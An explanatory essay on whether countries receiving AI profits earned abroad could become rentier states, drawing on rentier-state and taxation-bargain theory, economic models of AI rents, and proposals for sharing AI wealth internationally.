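# Political consequences for states whose citizens live on AI profits earned abroad

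## What an AI rent is and the three ways it can reach another country

A rentier state gets a large share of its revenue from abroad, without much work by its own people, instead of from taxing them. Scholars of the Middle East developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to explain oil exporters such as Iran and Kuwait, and soon extended it to governments living partly on foreign aid, canal fees and pipeline royalties. Artificial intelligence (AI) may produce another kind. A handful of companies, most of them American, control the strongest AI models and the chips that run them. If their profits become very large, and part of the money goes to countries that have no such companies, some states could come to live on it. Those states might then develop the problems that researchers report in oil states and aid-dependent states: rulers who don't need to bargain with taxpayers, governments that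 nobody can hold to account, and obedience to whoever pays.

### Rent

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep the owner of something supplying it. Suppose a company sells an AI service worldwide, a billion hours of automated office work a year, at $10 an hour. Electricity, chips and support staff cost $3 for each hour sold. Training the model, and the research behind it, comes to another $2. Investors need $1 to prefer this venture to other uses of their money. The company would therefore stay in business at a price of $6, and the remaining $4 is rent, or $4 billion a year. (Its accountants would report a profit of $5 billion, because ordinary accounts do not treat the investors' required return as a cost.)

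The $4 rent lasts only as long as rivals cannot offer the same thing. If a competitor with an equally good model enters, the price falls toward $6 and customers keep the difference. A country that hopes for a share of AI rents is usually a customer as well, so its interests are mixed. If its people buy 100 million of those hours, they pay $400 million of the rent, and some of what later arrives from abroad is their own money coming back. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) describes the same tension inside a single country, where opening up a concentrated AI market may be fairer but can shrink the rent that a government could share out.

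In the strict sense, an AI rent is only the profit above what is needed to keep the owners supplying AI. Measuring it is harder than the example suggests, because once the model is trained, the company would go on selling at any price above its $3 running cost. Subtracting only running costs leaves a surplus of $7 an hour, but a tax that took all $7 would leave nobody a reason to train the next model. Writers also use the term loosely. Nayebi uses "AI rents" for all the capital income attributable to AI that a public authority could capture, which would include the investors' ordinary $1.

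In *The real question about the world's AI future*, the economists Hausmann and Velasco estimate how much revenue eleven American technology businesses, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, would need in 2036 to justify today's valuations. They assume share prices of 20 times earnings, net profit margins of 20 percent, and 65 percent of new revenue coming from abroad. On those assumptions, the firms would take in an extra $2.4 trillion a year from foreign customers, roughly the current value of all US goods exports. At a 20 percent margin, that revenue would yield about $480 billion of profit, part of which would be ordinary return on investment. The estimate reflects what shareholders seem to expect and is not a forecast, and Hausmann and Velasco leave open whether the shareholders are wrong.

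### External rent and the rentier state

A country receives external rent when it gets income from abroad without much work by its own people. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) gives the standard account of what this does to a state and lists four features of a rentier state.

1. Rent predominates in the economy. Every economy contains some rent, so Beblawi treats the point at which it predominates as a matter for judgment.
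2. The rent comes from outside. A landlord living on domestic rent needs tenants who produce something, so domestic rent only moves money around within a working economy. External rent can carry a country that produces very little.
3. Few people generate the rent, and everyone else distributes it or spends it. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, 2 to 3 percent of the labor force produced and distributed the oil wealth. A country living on tourism fails this test however much it depends on foreigners, because most of its people work for the money. AI rent from abroad might need no local workers at all.
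4. The government is the principal recipient. Oil royalties go to the state almost automatically. AI money need not, so whether it would create a rentier state in Beblawi's sense depends on how it arrives.

None of this sets how large the external share must be. Beblawi's essay also appears in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani. Luciani's own chapter separates "allocation states", which hand out income from abroad, from "production states", which live off their domestic economies. Later writers usually cite Luciani for a cut-off of 40 percent of revenue from foreign sources. The Arab oil states that Beblawi described were far above it, with oil supplying more than 90 percent of budget revenue. Norway, at about 30 percent, would fall below it, although people often call it a rentier state. The cut-off is a convention, and there is no particular reason to think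 a government at 39 percent behaves differently from one at 41.

If the government of a country of five million people collects $1.5 billion a year in taxes and also receives $1 billion a year of the AI company's rent, external rent makes up 40 percent of its revenue, which is right at the threshold. If AI then takes over much of the work its citizens used to do and tax receipts fall by half, the external share rises to 57 percent even though the rent hasn't grown. A state can therefore become a rentier because its tax base shrinks, and AI could plausibly bring in external rent and shrink the tax base at the same time.

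### Three routes

The same $1 billion could come as a treasury transfer to the receiving government, a direct payment to individuals, or the yield on an owned claim, meaning shares or fund units that the receiving state or its citizens hold by right.

The payer of a treasury transfer might be an AI company, the government of the country where the company is based, or an international fund. The payer normally decides the amount, perhaps by a formula in a treaty, and can stop the money simply by missing a payment. The money goes through the recipient country's finance ministry and then its spending ministries, and officials at each stage can divert some of it.

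In one variant, the receiving government has more say because it taxes a foreign AI company's local sales and sets the rate itself. *Libya's Revolution Revisited* (1986), an article from the Middle East research group MERIP, defines rentier states by the taxes and royalties they levy on foreign persons and companies. Hausmann and Velasco expect a large struggle over who may tax AI rents, and they see the current disputes over digital services taxes as a mild prelude. The company can respond by leaving the market or raising its local prices. If it raises prices, the country's own residents end up paying, which makes the tax in effect a domestic one.

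A direct payment goes to citizens without passing through the treasury. Each of the five million people would get $200 a year, and the government would receive nothing unless it taxed the payments. A 10 percent tax would raise $100 million, about 6 percent of government revenue, but the government would have to collect it from citizens. The payer still sets the amount and can stop paying everybody, one district, or a list of named people. The receiving government can also stop the money by forbidding banks and mobile-phone companies to pass it on. Somebody also has to keep a register of who lives in the country and qualifies. In many places only the government has such a register, so it may regain a role in the payments by controlling who is on it.

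The nearest existing case is remittances, the money migrants send home. Beblawi observed that where external income goes to people other than the state, the state tends to court them, for instance with tax exemptions. The comparison is imperfect because, as he recognized, migrants work for this money, even if it looks more like aid from the receiving country's side. Nobody in or from the receiving country would have worked for an AI payment.

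Owned claims work differently because the holder has a right to the income. If AI shares pay out 4 percent of their value each year, the country would need $25 billion worth of them to receive its $1 billion. The dividend depends on the company's profits and its board. The board can cut it, but as a rule must do so for all holders of the same shares, so it cannot easily punish one country. The bigger danger is the government of the company's home country, which can tax dividends as they leave, freeze the account or, at the extreme, seize the shares. The holder's right depends on that country's courts to enforce it. The income passes through a custodian bank and perhaps a fund manager before reaching either citizens' accounts or the state.

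Foreigners already hold such claims. According to Hausmann and Velasco, they reportedly own 15 to 20 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If foreigners held the same share of the eleven firms, they would own $72 billion to $96 billion of the hypothetical $480 billion, though most of these holders presumably live in countries that are already rich. Governments can also hold shares on a large scale. Nayebi contrasts countries that would capture AI income mainly through taxes with Singapore and Abu Dhabi, where the state takes its part through ownership.

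State ownership does not stop a country from being a rentier state, however, because a government that lives on dividends needs taxpayers no more than one that lives on oil does. The Belfer Center (2026), a research institute at Harvard, counts income from sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that a state owns) among five forms of rent in the Middle East, along with oil and gas exports, trade routes such as the Suez Canal, foreign aid and land sales.

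### What people fear

The oldest of the fears concerns the tax bargain, in which rulers who need taxes give taxpayers services or a say in government. Taxing people takes rules, a bureaucracy and at least their grudging consent. According to MERIP, a rentier government needs only a few professionals to negotiate with the foreign companies, which in effect collect the revenue for it. Beblawi thought that citizens who pay virtually no taxes demand far less political participation. Moore, in *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance*, states the general expectation for the opposite case, that governments that depend on broad taxes tend to end up under binding constraints, with representative institutions. Moore calls this a proposition and admits to stating it "very crudely", and it still has to be tested against the evidence.

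Accountability is citizens' ability to find out what rulers do and to reward or punish them for it. Beblawi wrote that budgets in the oil states were programs for spending money that collected hardly anything from the population, and that ministers often ran private businesses while in office. AI rents could make it even harder for citizens to check what their rulers do. An oil shipment has a volume and a market price, but the AI company's rent in the example depends on what it spent on training and what return its investors needed. The officials who negotiated the deal would know much more about those amounts than any voter or journalist at home.

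Payer leverage is the influence that comes from being able to stop, cut or attach conditions to payments. In a case Beblawi describes from the 1970s, Arab oil states had been supporting Egypt when it made the Camp David accords with Israel. A summit in Baghdad then released them from their commitments to Egypt, and the money went to Iraq, Syria and the Palestine Liberation Organization instead. Recipients could also put pressure on payers. Beblawi reads much of this aid as money paid to avoid trouble, and two of the payers, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, suffered bombings and other attacks that he took as a message. A small country living on AI rents would probably have less to threaten its payer with. It might also rely on the same company for the AI that runs its hospitals and tax office, so the payer could withdraw the service along with the money.

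These dangers can occur separately. If the state holds the shares, the payer has less influence, but the tax bargain is as vulnerable as it is with oil. Direct payments keep the government dependent on its taxpayers but give the payer influence over millions of households. The theory also allows for rentier states to develop differently. In *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*, the political scientist Matthew Gray points out that Kuwait has an active parliament while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have almost no democratic institutions, though all three live on oil. Gray still holds that rents spare Gulf rulers from democracy, but he rejects the early claim that rents free them from society altogether.

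The essay The Intelligence Curse uses much of the same vocabulary to describe a different worry, in which a state that owns or hosts a powerful AI industry stops investing in its own people because it no longer needs their work or taxes. In that case, the owners and the neglected citizens live under one government, which could tax, regulate or nationalize the companies if its citizens could make it do so. When the profits go to another country, the receiving government has none of those powers over the companies' operations in their home country, and its citizens have no vote where the decisions are made. Their complaint would also be different, because they would be receiving money and the problem would be its effect on their politics.

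No country yet lives mainly on AI rents, so all the evidence is by analogy. It consists of cross-country statistics on oil and democracy, comparisons of taxes with windfalls (public revenue that does not come from taxing residents) within single countries, research on foreign aid, cases of payers using their leverage, studies of money paid directly to people, and the record of a few countries that already live on foreign income. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier*, argues that writers on the Middle East have relied too heavily on oil and should treat aid and remittances as rents too. These kinds of evidence may conflict, though. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* points out that aid and oil look alike as revenue, yet researchers have tended to ask whether oil hinders democracy and whether aid promotes it.

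## Who would pay whom: economic models and proposals for sharing AI profits across borders

Whether any state will live on AI profits earned abroad depends on how much AI concentrates income in the countries that own it, and on whether those countries share some of that income. Economists have modeled the concentration in several ways, and they disagree about whether poor countries would grow richer but fall further behind, or would become poorer. Sharing the income is mostly still at the proposal stage, and many of the recent proposals would share it only within the United States.

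### Wages converge, AI rents diverge

The simplest model, from 2026, applies the Heckscher-Ohlin theory of trade to AI. In that theory, countries export goods that make heavy use of whatever they have in abundance. The model divides the world into a North with many skilled workers and a South with many unskilled ones. It assumes that AI replaces skilled workers but does not affect unskilled work, on the grounds that AI is reaching office work such as spreadsheets and emails before garment making and cobalt mining. In the model, trade equalizes pay for the same kind of work everywhere, so the North is richer only because more of its people are skilled and skilled work pays better.

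To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose skilled work pays 3 and unskilled work pays 1. Three-quarters of Northerners are skilled, against one in eight Southerners, so average pay is 2.5 in the North and 1.25 in the South, a ratio of 2. Then AI becomes able to do any skilled job in unlimited quantities. Skilled pay falls, and unskilled pay rises because there is now so much cheap skilled work to combine with unskilled work, until both reach, say, 1.5. Everybody then earns the same wage, so the wage gap between North and South disappears.

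But the money that skilled workers used to earn now goes to whoever owns the models, chips and data centers. Suppose there are four Southerners for every Northerner, and AI rents come to 10 per Northerner. The 2026 application assumes that the North owns 80 percent of these rents. Each Northerner then gets 8 on top of the wage of 1.5, for an income of 9.5. The remaining 2 is split among four Southerners, so each gets 0.5 on top of the same wage, for an income of 2. The average Southerner is better off than before (2 instead of 1.25), but the ratio of Northern to Southern income has risen from 2 to almost 5.

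To keep the income ratio at 2 in this example, the South would have to own 57 percent of the rents. The required share rises toward two-thirds, roughly the threshold in the 2026 application, as rents grow relative to wages. It also depends on the starting income ratio. When rents dwarf wages, the required share is 4/(4 + R), where R is the starting ratio and 4 is the number of Southerners per Northerner. A starting ratio of 5 lowers the share to 44 percent, because a smaller share is enough to keep an already wide gap from growing. The South currently owns a low single-digit percentage of the world's AI capital, far below any of these shares.

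By the same arithmetic, the larger the South's share of AI rents, the more it would depend on them. With 20 percent of the rents, a quarter of the average Southerner's income would come from them. With 57 percent, the average income would be about 2.9, and nearly half of it would be AI rent.

That need not make Southern countries rentier states. In this model, a country can own a share of AI rents by holding foreign stock or by building part of the AI supply chain with local workers. Beblawi's definition of a rentier state excludes income that much of the population works for, so the second route need not create one. Hosting foreign-owned data centers is a poor substitute for either, because the owner pays the host country for land and electricity, and those payments stay about the same however valuable the AI becomes.

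The model has some large weaknesses, most of which its users admit:

- Pay for the same work is nowhere near equal across countries.
- Differences in skills explain only about half of the income gap between countries, according to the research that tries to divide it up.
- AI might make skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them. Then the North would gain on wages as well as rents.
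- Nothing grows in the model. Countries cannot accumulate capital or move from simple exports to more complex ones, which is how poor countries have usually caught up.

### When machines replace cheap labor

The wage result also depends on which workers the machines replace. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, consider machines that replace cheap labor, which is what many developing countries have to sell. In their model, the world produces output *Y* from capital *K* and labor *L*:

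Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Owners of capital receive a share α of all income, and workers receive the rest. When a new technology lets machines take over some tasks, α rises. Output also grows, which pushes wages up (the productivity effect), but workers receive a smaller share of it, which pushes wages down (the displacement effect).

If there are four units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.5 to 0.6, output per worker rises 15 percent, from 2 to about 2.3, but the wage falls from 1 to 0.92. A country that owns no capital and sells the world only its labor, in the form of T-shirts, loses 8 percent of its income while the world as a whole gets richer. With 20 units of capital per worker, the wage would rise instead, because labor would be so scarce that the gain from relieving the shortage would outweigh the loss from displacement. For small increases in α, the wage rises only if there are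 more than e^(1/(1−α)) units of capital per worker, or about 7.4 when α is 0.5.

Here the South can become poorer in absolute terms, unlike in the North–South trade model. The loss may be temporary. If capital and labor are the only inputs, investors eventually respond to the new technology by building more capital, and under standard assumptions about saving, workers end up better off than they were at the start. But if production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land, its owners may absorb the gains, and workers can lose permanently.

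Korinek and Stiglitz apply the same analysis to technology that reduces the need for natural resources, where the losers include existing rentier states. An oil exporter whose customers need less oil would become resource-poor but still have the developmental problems it had when it was resource-rich. Some governments could therefore lose one external rent and seek another at about the time AI rents become available.

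Within a single country, a government can fairly easily compensate workers who lose out. Owners of capital did nothing to bring about the extra return from AI, so the government can tax part of it with little effect on incentives and give the money to those workers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no global system does this between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens, even when a transfer would leave everybody better off. They suggest international tax rules that would let a country tax digital transactions inside its borders.

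### Catch-up growth

For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and techniques made their large supply of underused labor more productive. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that this would end once machines can do all the work. Equipment would no longer need local workers, so it could go anywhere, and a country's relative income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it had at the beginning. Natural resources would help only a few countries, because they earn around 5 percent of world income and foreigners own a large part of those in the developing world, including about half of South Africa's.

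If that is right, what a country owns when the transition starts matters more than almost anything it does afterward. Access to ownership is also uneven. Trammell and Patel note that private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and that AI startups are part of this trend. The sultan of Oman can buy into such a company, but an ordinary American with a retirement account cannot do so directly. For poor countries, this makes it more likely that any claims on AI belong to the state rather than to citizens, which lets rulers govern without having to depend on taxpayers.

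In a less final version of the story, poor countries also grow through AI, but later. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though the new technology eventually reached Mali.

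*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) sets out the model behind that essay. Firms hand a task to a machine when the machine is cheaper than a person. This happens later in a poor country, because wages are lower and because unreliable power, expensive loans and a shortage of engineers make machines cost more to run. If the cost of machines relative to wages is ten times higher in the poor country, and machine costs halve every three years, the poor country reaches the ratio the rich country started with after a little over three halvings, or about ten years.

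Annual growth in the rich country rises from 2 percent to 18 percent over 15 years. The poor country's growth accelerates in the same way, but a decade later. By year 25, its income is just over a fifth of what it would have been if it had adopted AI at once. Its growth is by then equally fast with or without the delay, so the income gap never closes.

The factor of five comes from assuming complete automation and 18 percent growth, a figure Latham-Proença takes from someone else's numerical scenario and does not treat as an estimate. If machines take over only half of the tasks that people still do, growth peaks at 7.7 percent, and by the same formula the poor country's loss from the delay is a factor of about 1.8.

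The two accounts imply different kinds of dependence. If poor countries' incomes remain tied to what they owned at the start, a state that lives on AI rents may do so indefinitely. If growth merely arrives late, foreign AI money would matter most before growth accelerates, and a payment of fixed size would then shrink quickly relative to local income. Even a decade of waiting could do damage if a government let its tax office decay in that time.

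### If competition removes the rent

All this depends on there being a large profit to share, but competition between equally good models could lower prices so that users get the benefit instead. A clinic in Kenya would then pay little more for diagnoses than the cost of the electricity and chips. Its government would have no AI rent to live on, though it might not need any.

Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert and charge high prices for water. Each can gain by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total than before, and everyone who drinks benefits. Trammell and Patel think capital has behaved like this through most of history. They expect this to change after full automation, because robots that need no workers remain useful however many there are, and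 the owners' share of income then approaches 100 percent.

This requires no monopoly, because most of the owners' income in that world would be the ordinary return on capital rather than AI rent in the strict sense. Competition could therefore eliminate the profits that a windfall tax targets and still leave enormous incomes with whoever owns the machines. In that case, a poor country would receive dividends if it held shares in the machines, but nothing from a claim on monopoly profits.

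The answer probably varies across the industry, because chips, models and applications face very different amounts of competition.

The share prices that Hausmann and Velasco examined make sense only if investors expect profits to stay large despite that competition, but investors have been wrong about new technologies before.

### The proposals

The oldest plan still cited is the Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. An AI company would sign it early, while giant profits were hypothetical and the company had little to lose by promising to share them. If its profits later passed some very high threshold, such as 1 percent of world output, it would have to give a rising share of them to benefit humanity. Signing would be voluntary, but the signed promise would be a contract. The proposal left open which people or governments would receive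 the money.

A clause with a trigger of one percent of world output, now more than $1 trillion a year, would probably pay nothing. Hausmann and Velasco's assumptions imply roughly $740 billion of extra profit from domestic and foreign customers together, spread over eleven firms.

Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution*, on behalf of the Windfall Trust, for a global dividend system that would share concentrated AI wealth worldwide if AI breaks the link between work and income. Yelizarova wants planning to begin now, before the wealth arrives. The system is a proposed institution, and nobody has a duty to pay into it.

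In June 2026, the World Inequality Lab, a research center in Paris associated with Thomas Piketty, proposed country dividends and a World Sovereign Fund. Anthropic followed with a Public Benefit Fund in October. Country dividends would presumably reach governments first, which makes them the kind of payment most likely to create rentier states.

The most specific sum comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay it until 2040. The US government charges fees for permits to run computing power and robots and pays most of the proceeds to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, it also pays about 4 billion adults in the rest of the world an average of $1,200 a year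 each, excluding China because it has its own AI boom. The foreign payment reaches $10,000 by 2035.

Under the plan, the United States government alone would make a direct payment, though nothing obliges it to. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan and predicts that the effects it describes would follow if governments adopted it.

Americans would receive much more per person than foreigners. Benzinga gives the domestic dividend as $45,000 per person in 2032 and $1 million in 2035, a hundred times the foreign payment that year. If about 270 million American adults received the dividend, foreigners would get around 13 percent of the combined total in 2035, although they would outnumber the American recipients by about fifteen to one.

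The other American plans of 2026 are less generous to people abroad. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, announced an AI dividend as insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to share AI wealth would likewise pay only Americans. OpenAI also reportedly offered the Trump administration a 5 percent stake in the company. If the profits come largely from foreign customers, plans like these would move money from the rest of the world to American households.

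The plans stop at national borders because recipients abroad would lack the protections that sustain transfers at home. Epoch AI, a research group, observes that every developed country already supports large numbers of people whose labor the market values little, above all the elderly, and that no law of nature prevents this from continuing. Such transfers last partly because taxpayers enforce them on each other by funding the courts that pursue rich citizens who cheat. A pensioner in Ohio has those courts and a vote, while a recipient in Malawi would have neither in the country that was paying.

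The payer would also need to keep its own tax base. Trammell and Patel point out that investors can escape a tax on capital by putting new investment elsewhere, and that fast growth makes this quicker. If two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, the lower-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade at a return of 5 percent a year, or after one year at a return of 100 percent. They consider a global tax on capital essential and very hard to achieve, and they call redistribution between countries "even more utopian".

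Payers might still have their own reasons to share AI profits. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* groups the motives for sharing into economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitics, which includes getting other countries to cooperate on governing AI. Because the payer gets something in return, a payment that buys cooperation is more credible than a gift and is likely to come with conditions.

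### What $1,200 a year would do to three budgets

Paying $1,200 a year to each of 4 billion adults would cost $4.8 trillion a year. That is about 23 times the official aid from the main donor countries in 2024, which was about $210 billion, and ten times the $480 billion of foreign profit that Hausmann and Velasco derived from current share prices. The payment would be impossible in an economy like today's, and the scenario relies on AI making the world far richer first. Paying $10,000 each would cost $40 trillion a year, about a third of what the world now produces.

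The table compares the payment with the economies of a low-income, a lower-middle-income and an upper-middle-income country. The income and tax figures are rough ones for the mid-2020s. Only adults receive the payment, so $1,200 per adult comes to $600 per inhabitant in Malawi, where about half the population is under 18, and $900 in Brazil. The last three columns assume that the money goes to the treasury and that the government's only other revenue is tax.

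| Country | Income per inhabitant | Tax revenue per inhabitant | Payment per inhabitant | External share of revenue at $1,200 per adult | External share at $10,000 per adult | Payment per adult that brings the share to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | $550 | $66 | $600 | 90% | 99% | $88 |
| Kenya | $2,200 | $330 | $660 | 67% | 94% | $400 |
| Brazil | $10,300 | $3,300 | $900 | 21% | 69% | $2,930 |

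The payment would exceed Malawi's current economic output, and the country's government would get nine-tenths of its revenue from abroad, about the same share as the Arab oil states in the 1980s. Kenya would also be well above the conventional 40 percent threshold. Brazil would stay below it unless AI also eroded its tax base. If Brazilian tax receipts fell by half, the share of revenue from abroad would rise to 35 percent with no change in the payment.

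The last column matters more than the headline sum, because much smaller schemes are easier to imagine. If the whole $480 billion went to the same 4 billion adults, at $120 each, it would supply 17 percent of revenue in Kenya, under 3 percent in Brazil and 48 percent in Malawi. Malawi's real figure would be higher, because its government already receives foreign aid, which the table leaves out. The poorest states could therefore become rentiers on sums that would add little to revenue in middle-income countries.

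None of this would happen automatically if the money went straight to people, as in the AI 2040 scenario. Malawi's treasury would receive nothing at first. But people would spend most of their $600, and if sales taxes and import duties took a tenth of the $600, the government would collect $60 per inhabitant on top of its present $66. Nearly half of its revenue would then depend on a decision in Washington, even though it had raised all of it by taxing its own residents. The usual definition of a rentier state doesn't clearly cover this case. Whether such a government would behave like an oil state or an ordinary tax state depends on why taxation makes rulers answer to the people they tax.

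## Theory: why the source of a government's money may change how it rules

Long before oil, people noticed that countries with easy money did not always do well. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* quotes David Ricardo's 1817 remark that Spain and Portugal, which owned the gold and silver mines, were perhaps the poorest countries in Europe after Poland. Ricardo was writing about their economies, and the claim that such money also changes how a government rules comes mainly from Hossein Mahdavy, an economist writing about Iran in 1970.

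Mahdavy dated the change in the Middle East to about 1950–56, when governments began to receive much more of the money from oil. Iran's 1954 agreement with a group of foreign oil companies gave it half of their profits. The government could build dams and enlarge its army without taking the money from anyone at home. Mahdavy thought this made it unusually independent of its people, because it could buy off some critics and coerce others. But he also thought that a government that never built the offices needed to tax its people would probably be bad at other things that take a lot of organization. He defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments", which covers payments from an AI company or the US Treasury as well as oil royalties.

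The argument that later writers built on this has four steps.

1. A ruler needs money to stay in power.
2. When the money comes from residents, they can keep some of it back. They can hide income, bribe the collector, stop working, leave or revolt.
3. Preventing all of this by force is expensive. It is often cheaper to get people to pay willingly, by giving them services or a say in how the government spends the money.
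4. A ruler with enough money from abroad can do without their taxes, and so has less reason to offer them anything.

Steps 2 and 3 come from European history, and historians disagree most about step 3.

### Rulers who have to bargain

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) compares early European governments to protection rackets. In an example from the historian Frederic Lane, a prince spends 50 million pounds on an army that keeps out foreign enemies and controls his own subjects. He collects 75 million in taxes and keeps the other 25 million as tribute. A king who in effect owns the government will make the tribute as large as he can, while citizens who controlled it would want it as small as possible. In Tilly's account, kings accepted limits on their power because they needed money for wars and their subjects resisted paying. He admits the essay offers hardly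 any evidence for this.

Tilly was writing partly about poor countries in the 1980s. Many had received their weapons and military organization from a great power, so their rulers had never had to come to terms with their subjects to get an army. Money from a foreign AI company could let rulers fund the rest of the government without coming to terms with their subjects either.

Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) turns this history into a general theory. Rulers raise as much revenue as they can within limits set by their subjects' bargaining power, the cost of assessing and collecting taxes, and the rulers' own need to think about the future. The cheapest taxes to collect depend on what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay, knowing that the state will punish them if they don't. Blanton and Fargher (2009) explain in *Collective Action in the Evolution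 of Pre-Modern States* that people may stop cooperating if they doubt that the ruler will keep the agreement or see others getting away without paying.

This gives people power only over a ruler who depends on a broad public for money. Blanton and Fargher therefore count income from a king's own estates or a trade monopoly as "external" even when it arises inside the country. They expect rulers who rely on such income to provide fewer roads, less clean water and less protection from crime. By that reasoning, a state that owned a domestic AI monopoly would have the same problem as one that received AI rents from abroad.

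Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that taxpayers who can move their assets get more from the government in return for their taxes. A medieval king who wanted to tax a wool merchant had to give more weight to the merchant's wishes than to a landowner's, because the merchant could sell in another port while the landowner couldn't move his fields. Applied to AI, this argument is bad news for citizens, because a foreign AI company that pays tax on its local sales can leave the country far more easily than its customers can. If the company supplies much of the state's revenue, Bates and Lien's reasoning implies that the government will adjust its policies to suit the company.

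### Taxes without a bargain

Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that the English Parliament, the standard example of rulers giving taxpayers a say in return for money, began instead as an obligation imposed by the king. In the thirteenth century, the king ordered nobles to attend and could penalize those who stayed away. He also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to commit them, so that nobody at home could refuse to pay afterward. The communities bore the expense, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. Only by the early 1400s were people competing for seats.

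France had much more bargaining. Its assemblies claimed the right to judge whether a war was necessary, and sometimes got their money back if the war did not happen. But the king was too weak to make them commit the whole country, and the national assembly did not meet between 1614 and 1789.

Boucoyannis concludes that the power to tax came first, and that demands for a say came later from people who were already paying and couldn't avoid it. Taxing the nobles mattered most, because they were best able to stand up to the king and heavy taxes gave them a reason to do so through Parliament. She accepts that bargaining may explain how established parliaments later gained more powers.

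If she is right, step 3 is wrong about how representation began, though it still matters who pays taxes. A poor country with a weak tax office would not become more accountable just because it lacked money, so a large AI transfer would reduce its accountability less today than the bargaining theory implies. But the transfer would also remove much of the government's reason to build a better tax office, and with it the prospect that the country's richest people would one day owe enough tax to organize over it.

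Resistance to taxes can also help people by showing the ruler that taxes may be too high. In the formal model of *No Taxation without Administration*, even a revolt with little chance of winning sends this signal, and the Crown may lower taxes after putting it down. As officials get better at assessing wealth, taxes rise and violent resistance declines. A government that lived on foreign money would have less need to find out what its people earn or how much they will put up with.

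### Low taxes, favors, repression and blocked social change

Step 4 combines several effects. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tests separately whether oil wealth reduces public pressure on the government through low taxes and generous spending, whether it pays for repression, and whether it fails to bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. A payment from abroad could have some of these effects without the others.

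Some political scientists think that people demand representation when taxes rise, and others that they demand it when they get too little in return for their taxes. Suppose a government collects 20 in taxes and spends it all on services, so citizens get 1 unit of services for each unit of tax. It then receives another 40 from abroad, and officials steal half of the total budget of 60. The remaining 30 gives citizens 1.5 units of services for each unit of tax. People who judge the government by what they get for their taxes would have less reason to complain than before, even though officials now steal 30 instead of nothing.

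Governments can also buy loyalty. Beblawi describes how the ruler of Kuwait won over leading families in the early 1950s by having the state buy land at prices that had little to do with its market value. Across the oil states, most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. Foreign companies also had to sell through local agents by law, so a family that represented a brand of car could live well on that alone. A government that received AI rents could grant similar privileges, such as giving one family the exclusive right to resell a company's AI services.

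However, the money may never reach ordinary people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource rents of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share the money if they fear a revolt, and otherwise tend to keep it for a small circle.

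A ruler can spend the money on soldiers and police instead. Repression usually reduces a government's revenue, because people who are frightened or in prison produce less and pay less tax. Oil revenue keeps coming in as long as the army holds the oil fields, but an AI transfer would go to whichever group the payer recognized as the government. That would probably make seizing the capital city more tempting. The payer could also stop the money if soldiers started shooting demonstrators, whereas oil customers have seldom stopped buying for that reason.

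Blocked social change is a slower mechanism. In most countries that became rich, people moved to cities, went to school and took specialized jobs, and many of them joined unions, professional associations and parties. Oil can raise incomes without much of this. AI rents could do the same, because the payments would not bring people together at work. This could happen even if the rents went straight to households and the government had to fund all its spending through taxes.

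### Could outside money steady a democracy?

In *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, Kevin Morrison argues that outside money helps whatever regime is already in place, not only dictatorships. In his theory, a rich elite and a poorer majority fight over how much the rich should pay in taxes.

In a dictatorship, the elite rules and the main danger to it is a revolt by the majority. Non-tax revenue lets the elite spend more on the poor without paying for it themselves. In a democracy, the majority rules and the main danger is a coup by rich people who resent their taxes. Non-tax revenue lets the majority tax them less, which makes a coup less attractive.

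Morrison defines non-tax revenue as all government spending beyond what taxes raise, so it includes aid, borrowing and the income of state oil companies. In his data for 1973–2001, it paid for 27 percent of government spending on average. He estimated that if a country fell from the 90th percentile of non-tax revenue per person to the 10th, the probability of a regime change would rise by 132 percent in a fairly firm dictatorship and by 1,171 percent in a fairly firm democracy. As his theory predicts, dictatorships with more of this revenue spent more on health, education, housing and welfare, while democracies with more of it collected less in income taxes.

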